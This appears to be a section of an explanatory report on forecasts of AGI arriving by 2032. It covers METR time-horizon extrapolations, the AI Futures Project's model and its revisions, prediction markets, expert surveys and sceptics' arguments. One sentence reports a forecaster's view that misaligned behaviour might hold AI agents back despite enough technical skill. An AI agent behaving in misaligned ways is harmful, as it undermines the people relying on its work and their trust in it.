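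Waiting would achieve even less if only one company did it. Burtsev shows that companies can sustain the loop together even when none could alone. Suppose two companies each have a reproduction number of 0.7 from their own research, and each gains another 0.4 from the other's published results, tools and departing staff. Their combined number is 1.1, which is above the threshold of 1. If only one waits, the other's cycle continues at the same speed, and its discoveries still reach the company that is waiting.

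Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14-day commitment hopelessly inadequate. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues for many years of slowdown, probably under an international agreement, and for a pause in AI research while governments try to negotiate that agreement. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. A slowdown of many years could by itself push AGI past 2032. The 60-day rule could do so only if AGI would otherwise arrive in the last few months before the deadline.

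## Forecasts of arrival by 2032 and how they are made

Published forecasts for the arrival of AGI, or something close to it, range from 2027 to 2116. Forecasters disagree about the pace of progress, use different methods, and often mean different things by AGI. Some extend a measured trend, some model how AI speeds up its own development, and others collect the judgements of people who follow the field.

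### Extending the time-horizon trend

Forecasters most often extend METR's time horizon, the length of task that an agent completes half the time. In March 2026 an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of about 16 hours. A full-time employee works about 2,000 hours a year, so a horizon of one work-year requires

$$\log_2\frac{2000}{16}\approx 7.0\ \text{doublings}$$

If the horizon keeps doubling every 129 days, it will reach that length in about September 2028. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of about 196 days for the whole record, including older models, which would move the date to December 2029. With METR's original 2025 estimate of seven months, the date would be about April 2030.

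An employer wouldn't keep an agent that fails at half of its year-long projects, though, and a higher success rate means a later date:

| Success rate | Horizon in March 2026 | One work-year, doubling every 129 days | One work-year, doubling every seven months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours | September 2028 | April 2030 |
| 80% | 3.1 hours | July 2029 | August 2031 |
| 99% | about 50 seconds | April 2032 | early 2036 |

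The last row is a rough calculation from Hamilton's curve for how success falls with task length, with $k$ held at 0.6. Nobody has measured a 99% horizon. If the row is roughly right, agents that can do a year's work very reliably will arrive either shortly before the 2032 deadline or well after it. The later dates also assume that the trend continues through the years around 2030, when growth in compute will probably weaken.

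The trend could also speed up. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon would reach a work-year in January 2028. Even infinitely many doublings would take only 129/(1 − 0.9) = 1,290 days in total, so the horizon would pass every finite length by September 2029. This could plausibly happen if an agent at some point had all the skills that longer tasks require, much as a person who can manage a two-year project can usually manage a four-year one. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, note that people strongly disagree about how much the trend will speed up, and that their answers lead to vastly different dates.

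An AI with a work-year horizon might still not be AGI, because METR's tasks need no experience of a particular workplace. It could finish a year-long programming project alone and still be unable to learn how one company handles its customers. Lifland and colleagues are unsure whether any finite horizon would be enough to replace even a company's programmers.

Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) raised a similar doubt about research. It considered an 80% horizon of one month unlikely by the start of 2028, and thought an AI at that level would probably still not fully automate AI research in the time required. The recent trend would reach one month in about March 2028, only slightly late, but it doesn't show whether such an AI could fully automate AI research in time.

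### How the AI Futures Model works

The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025, forecasts a series of milestones rather than a single arrival of AGI. An Automated Coder (AC) is an AI good enough that the leading company would rather dismiss its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) is an AI good enough that a company would rather keep its automated researchers than the world's best human ones. Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) equals or beats the best human specialists in nearly every kind of cognitive work. Under the working standard for AGI, an AI only has to match skilled people, so TED-AI would count as AGI, but an SAR might not.

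The project's model tracks effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. More chips and more research both raise it. As it rises, AI takes over more of the coding and gets better at choosing experiments. This leads to better algorithms, which raise effective compute again. Since August 2026 the model has also included the time needed to train a new system with the improved algorithms, which makes a very sudden acceleration less likely.

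The hard part is deciding how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs. The original version used time horizons for this. In August, Lifland and colleagues added two other yardsticks: the revenue of the leading AI company, and coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. They prefer uplift, and in their simplest version they assume that the gain above 1 grows exponentially:

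$$u(t)=1+(u_0-1)\,2^{t/d}$$

Here $u_0$ is the present uplift and $d$ is the doubling time. The formula subtracts 1 because a tool that doesn't help has an uplift of 1. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, estimated a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. The gain, which is the uplift minus 1, has to rise from 1 to 19. This takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. His estimates therefore put the Automated Coder's arrival in May 2028.

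The forecast date depends heavily on the present uplift, which nobody knows well. Anthropic's staff put it at 4, which would move the date to autumn 2027. A METR study found 1.04 to 1.2, and the low end would move the date to spring 2030. METR thinks its figures are too low, because programmers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part.

In the full model, Kokotajlo got almost the same date from all three yardsticks and took this as some reason for confidence. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because he guessed the inputs for all three. Lifland and colleagues admit that their existing views may have influenced such guesses, although they tried not to look at the results first. The yardsticks are also not independent, since better models raise horizons, uplift and revenue together.

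Each forecaster then adjusted the model's output by judgement. Their August dates for an Automated Coder were these:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The 10% dates are within five months of each other, while the 90% dates are forty years apart. Lifland moved his dates later to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and shortages of training data. Halstead thought the model's 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 was too confident and lowered it to 60%. One reason was that poor judgement or misaligned behaviour might hold agents back even when they had enough technical skill.

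### How the dates have moved

| Published | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 (intelligence explosion) | 2030 (superhuman coder) |
| December 2025 | late 2029 (AC) | early 2032 (AC) |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 (AC) | mid-2030 (AC) |
| August 2026 | November 2027 (AC) | January 2030 (AC) |
| November 2026 | 2027 (SAR) | 2027 (SAR) |

The title *AI 2027* was already slightly out of date when the scenario came out. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explains that Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2027 to 2028 during the writing, though he still considered 2027 the most likely year. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland says that moving the scenario to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of work.

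The forecasts then moved later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains the first shift back to earlier dates. New models had kept to the fast time-horizon trend, so Kokotajlo cut his estimate of its doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed him enough that he lowered the 80% horizon he thought an Automated Coder needed, from three years to one. This second change was a judgement about how to interpret the measurements, and at a four-month doubling time it alone brings the date forward by about six months.

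The largest revision came on 10 November 2026. It rested mainly on METR's assessment of Anthropic, with its estimated speed-up of 1.9 and its guess that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Eighty per cent of the extra 0.9 is 0.72, so Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, concluded that AI was speeding up progress about 1.7-fold. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance to an acceleration that large by November. They then estimated the arrival of an SAR in several ways:

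| Method | Date of an SAR |
|---|---|
| Keep only the model's simulated futures that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| Extend recent progress in research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift for each benchmark point | July or December 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much research it has automated | late 2027 |
| Extend the uplift that Anthropic's staff report | mid-2028 |

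All of them now expect an SAR in 2027, and they give TED-AI a 35 to 65% chance before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development much.

February 2027 is the least convincing of these dates. It comes from a small set of simulated futures that were unlikely under the model, and a model that was so wrong about the present may also be wrong about the future. Lifland and colleagues looked for the source of the error but reached no firm conclusion. The measurement could also be wrong. METR said it would not be surprised if the true speed-up were only 1.3, which by the same arithmetic would give an AI-driven acceleration of 1.24. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project distinguishes the 1.9, which a published curve supports, from the 80% and the 1.7, which have much less public evidence behind them.

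Different ways of comparing progress with the original scenario also give different results. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. The estimate rose to 75% in July and was 70 to 90% in August. In November, however, reality appeared to be five months ahead of the scenario. The earlier grades averaged many measures, including revenue and benchmark scores, while the November comparison used only the speed-up from AI. That speed-up matters most for what happens next, but it is one of the hardest measures to check.

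News articles often repeat dates that forecasters have abandoned. In January 2026, newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had pushed his forecast for superintelligence back to about 2034, a date he has since revised three times. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) came out two days after the November update but still used the project's April figures. Headlines also tend to leave out probabilities. In the headline of *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026), superintelligent AI "may arrive as soon as next year", which would be true whether the probability was 5% or 65%.

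Other forecasters moved in the same direction in November, though not always as far. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the probability of an SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Barring a slowdown, he would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He also reports that Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, a big change from December 2025, when Patel thought human-level continual learning might take another five to ten years. But many of these forecasters revised their estimates after reading the same METR report, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. Mowshowitz complains that they should have done so months earlier, when Anthropic and OpenAI were already describing the pace of their own work.

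The assumption that nobody slows development matters more as the forecast dates get closer. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. If governments did so, AGI might not arrive by 2032 even if the forecasts were right about what was technically possible.

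### Panels, platforms and surveys

In mid-2026, the median forecast on Metaculus, a site where anyone can submit and update forecasts, was that the first general AI would arrive on 8 November 2030. About 1,900 people had submitted forecasts. The middle half of the distribution ran from March 2028 to October 2036, which puts the probability of arrival by the end of 2032 between 50% and 75%. An early 2025 copy of the question, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), showed a median of April 2030, so the median moved seven months later during more than a year of fast progress.

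The Metaculus question defines AGI by its own criteria, which Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* copies. They require a single system that can reliably pass a two-hour conversation test with text, images and audio, in which judges try to expose it as a machine. The system must also assemble a model car, which the working standard wouldn't require, but neither task tests whether it can learn a job over several months. A system could therefore meet either definition without meeting the other.

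A panel of AI experts gave much later dates in April and May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. The system would have to beat a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in *every* mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that this happens before 2100 and, if it does, a median date of 2050. Superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting world events, also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

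The forecast is more sceptical than its headline date suggests, because it assumes that AGI arrives before 2100. On that assumption, the median expert gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2039. Multiplying by the 80% chance that it arrives before 2100 gives about 20% by 2039, and the chance by the end of 2032 must be lower still. Part of the difference from Metaculus comes from the word "every" in the panel's test. AI that could replace accountants, programmers and lawyers but not one unusual group of specialists would fail.

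But the same panel also underestimated the pace of progress on questions that can already be checked. Its experts predicted that the longest 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 would be 3.4 hours, but METR's figure for Mythos Preview reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed. The experts expected a horizon of eight hours by 2030, and superforecasters expected it by 2028. On the 129-day trend, models would reach eight hours in September 2026.

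The wording of a question can shift researchers' forecasts by decades. In a large 2023 survey, AI Impacts asked some researchers when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, without help. It asked others when machines could be built to do every occupation better and more cheaply. The researchers gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. Occupations consist of tasks, so the second date should not be 69 years later than the first. The researchers evidently had no firm estimate in mind, and the two wordings led them to imagine different things.

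In the survey that sceptics cite most often, from March 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) asked 475 people, mostly academics, how likely "scaling up current AI approaches" was to succeed in producing AGI, and 76% answered "unlikely" or "very unlikely". The question didn't mention a date, so the answers don't give a timeline. It also covered only scaling, so somebody who expected AGI by 2030 from a language model with lasting memory could have answered "very unlikely". The result is evidence of what researchers thought about scaling alone in early 2025, before most of the recent progress in mathematics and agents.

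| Forecasters | What has to arrive | Median date | When they answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus users | A system that passes a long conversation test and some practical tests | November 2030 | mid-2026 |
| Superforecasters | AI that beats top-tenth professionals in every desk occupation | 2047, if before 2100 | spring 2026 |
| AI experts | The same | 2050, if before 2100 | spring 2026 |
| Published AI researchers | AI that does every task better and more cheaply | 2047 | 2023 |
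| Published AI researchers | Machines that can do every occupation better and more cheaply | 2116 | 2023 |

All of these answers predate GPT-6 Astra and METR's assessment of Anthropic, so the same people might give earlier dates now. The heads of AI companies expect AGI sooner. Hassabis, whose Einstein test is one of the more demanding standards for AGI, said in October 2026 that it was two to three years away, which means late 2028 to late 2029. The *State of AI Report*, by the investor Nathan Benaich, predicts "AGI 2027". Lee objects that the report doesn't define AGI, so nobody will be able to tell whether the prediction came true. Benaich does grade his predictions every year. Of the ten he made in 2025, he counted two as right, five as partly right and three as wrong.

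### Who has been right so far?

Since early 2025, forecasters have mostly underestimated how fast AI would progress. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares predictions with what happened over the following 18 months. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, while AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Only company leaders were mostly too optimistic, and only slightly. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they promised within six months arrived within six to 18 months.

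Todd's forecasts were also too low, although he had argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility. In August 2025 he predicted that the best score on FrontierMath would be 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The best score was already 40% at the end of 2025 and reached 94% in September 2026. He also gave AI only a 7% chance of solving a mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems by the end of 2027. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for such a result was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Millennium problem on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow.

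Bold public predictions have a worse record. By September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five of them, and only one had come true, a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. Geoffrey Hinton had expected AI to make radiologists obsolete by 2021, and Amodei had expected it to write 90% of code by late 2025. Elon Musk had predicted AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman had predicted that agents would join the workforce that year. The site selects the most attention-grabbing claims, and five cases are too few for a success rate, but the one correct prediction was about a test with an official score, while three of the four failures were about work.

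Todd similarly found that forecasters underestimated benchmark scores and AI companies' revenue, but that most correctly expected no large effects on economic growth or employment by now. A forecaster who wants to correct for past mistakes should therefore expect AI to pass tests sooner than people predict, without assuming that it will take over jobs sooner by the same amount. The working standard for AGI includes learning a new job, so meeting it depends partly on the kind of progress that people have not underestimated.

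Neither subject expertise nor general forecasting skill settles whose forecasts to trust. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored 169 people on 38 questions they had answered in 2022 and found superforecasters and subject experts about equally accurate. Another group, which answered a survey about AI in 2025, predicted benchmarks better. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, that group's median predictions were about right on test scores and too low on revenue, and its median date for AI better than humans at every cognitive task was 2030. But the survey probably attracted people who already expected fast progress, since Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes it as a way to track something like the worldview of *AI 2027*. Accurate predictions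 of next year's scores also don't prove that someone is right about 2030, because a person can predict the rate of progress correctly and still misjudge how much progress AGI requires.

Each group has its own reasons to lean one way. Company leaders see unreleased models before anyone else, but they need investors and staff, and both are easier to attract if AGI seems close. The AI Futures Project wants a pause in AI development, and a near date makes a pause seem more urgent. A professional sceptic's reputation depends on AI disappointing people. Forecasting sites have less at stake, but 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* notes that good forecasters have proved themselves on current events, and their skill may not carry over to a radically new technology decades ahead. These motives are a reason to give more weight to forecasters who state definitions, give probabilities and publish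 their mistakes, though they don't show that any forecast is wrong. The AI Futures Project does these three things more thoroughly than most.

### The case against AGI by 2032

Yarrow Bouchard gave one of the most confident sceptical forecasts in October 2025, putting the chance of AGI within seven years at well below 0.1%. By Bouchard's definition, AGI must learn from as few examples as people do and match their reliability, creativity and ability to handle new problems. Bouchard considers LLM benchmarks poor evidence of these abilities because they are limited to tasks that a program can grade, and most intellectual work can't be graded that way. AI's economic value would be a better test, and in 2025 productivity gains looked small. Scaling was running into limits of data and money, and agents often failed at simple tasks. Bouchard therefore argues that AGI would need a new paradigm, which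 nobody could develop from first idea to finished system in seven years.

Bouchard expected no rapid progress on agentic tasks and said that LLMs had produced no novel scientific insight despite trillions of tokens. Progress in computer use and mathematics has since contradicted both of these supporting claims. The criticism of automatic grading has held up better, and so has the demand for data efficiency, at least for skills that take a person months to learn.

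Bouchard and a commenter on Bouchard's essay disagreed about how long a new paradigm would need. The commenter pointed out that in 2018, when LLMs were little more than an idea in a paper or two, someone would have called today's models absurdly unlikely within seven years. A new paradigm could now develop faster because researchers have more chips and better software. Bouchard answered that the comparison is evidence against near-term AGI. Seven years after the first GPT model, LLMs still weren't AGI, and even optimists thought they needed another two to seven. At that pace, the whole path would take nine to 14 years, so a paradigm that started in 2026 would not reach AGI by 2032. This is a good argument against most versions of the replacement answer, but a much weaker one against the extension answer, which would add new parts to a core that already exists.

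Bouchard's estimate is far too low for the argument behind it. Bouchard was about 95% confident that the chance of AGI is below 0.1%, leaving a 5% chance that the reasoning contains a mistake. If the chance of AGI in that case were only 3%, it would contribute 0.15% to the total, which is already above 0.1%. A sceptic can reasonably give AGI by 2032 a low probability, but one in a thousand would require near-certainty about a technology that has repeatedly surprised both sides.

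Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of LLMs, argues that neural networks become unreliable on cases too different from their training examples, and that AGI will also need symbolic reasoning and explicit world models. At the end of 2024 he bet Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, that no AI would be able to do at least eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027. The tasks include following a new film well enough to discuss its characters, writing an Oscar-worthy screenplay, and converting written mathematical proofs into a form that software can check. AI can now do the last of these on a large scale.

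Marcus has a poor record of predicting AI's progress in mathematics. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted the kind of mathematical breakthroughs that AI has since made, and Todd notes that Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". That should reduce confidence in Marcus's predictions about specific abilities. It affects his point about reliability less, since a system that proves a great theorem on one attempt in ten can still be too unreliable to do a job well.

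Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, is sceptical by Silicon Valley's standards. In October 2025 he told Patel that AGI was about a decade away, which would be around 2035. He did not doubt the basic approach, and thought the remaining problems were hard but solvable. He said that agents lacked continual learning, could not use a computer properly and did not handle enough kinds of input. Computer use has improved greatly in the year since, but continual learning in the sense he meant is still missing.

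### How the remaining gaps combine

A forecaster can also estimate the chance of closing each remaining gap and then combine the results. Take four: learning a job over months, staying reliable on long tasks, judging work that no program can grade, and understanding physical and visual situations. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each has an 80% chance of closing by the end of 2032. If the gaps are independent, the chance that all four close is

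$$0.8^4\approx 0.41$$

So someone can be fairly optimistic about closing each gap and still think AGI probably won't arrive by 2032. But the gaps aren't independent, because all four depend on investment and compute, and automated research could help close any of them. If they always closed or stayed open together, the chance of AGI would be 80%, the same as for each gap.

A case between these extremes is more realistic. Suppose there is a 60% chance that conditions are good, meaning that investment continues and automated research works, and each gap then has a 95% chance of closing. Otherwise each has a chance of 57.5%. The average for each gap is still 80%, and the chance for all four becomes

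$$0.6\times0.95^4+0.4\times0.575^4\approx 0.53$$

The other assumptions matter just as much. If each gap has a 70% chance of closing, the combined chance ranges from 24% when the gaps are independent to 70% when they all close together. At 90% each, the range is 66% to 90%. A forecaster who splits the same work into eight gaps and carelessly gives each one 80% gets only 17% if they are independent, which is a good reason to distrust long lists of obstacles. But four gaps may be too few, because a system that closed them all could reveal a fifth, previously unnoticed one.

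Multiplying the probabilities also leaves out other routes to AGI. Better notes might make weight updates unnecessary, or a different design might succeed where LLMs fail. If there were a 10% chance of AGI by another route whenever at least one of the four gaps stayed open, the estimate that assumes independence would rise from 41% to 47%.
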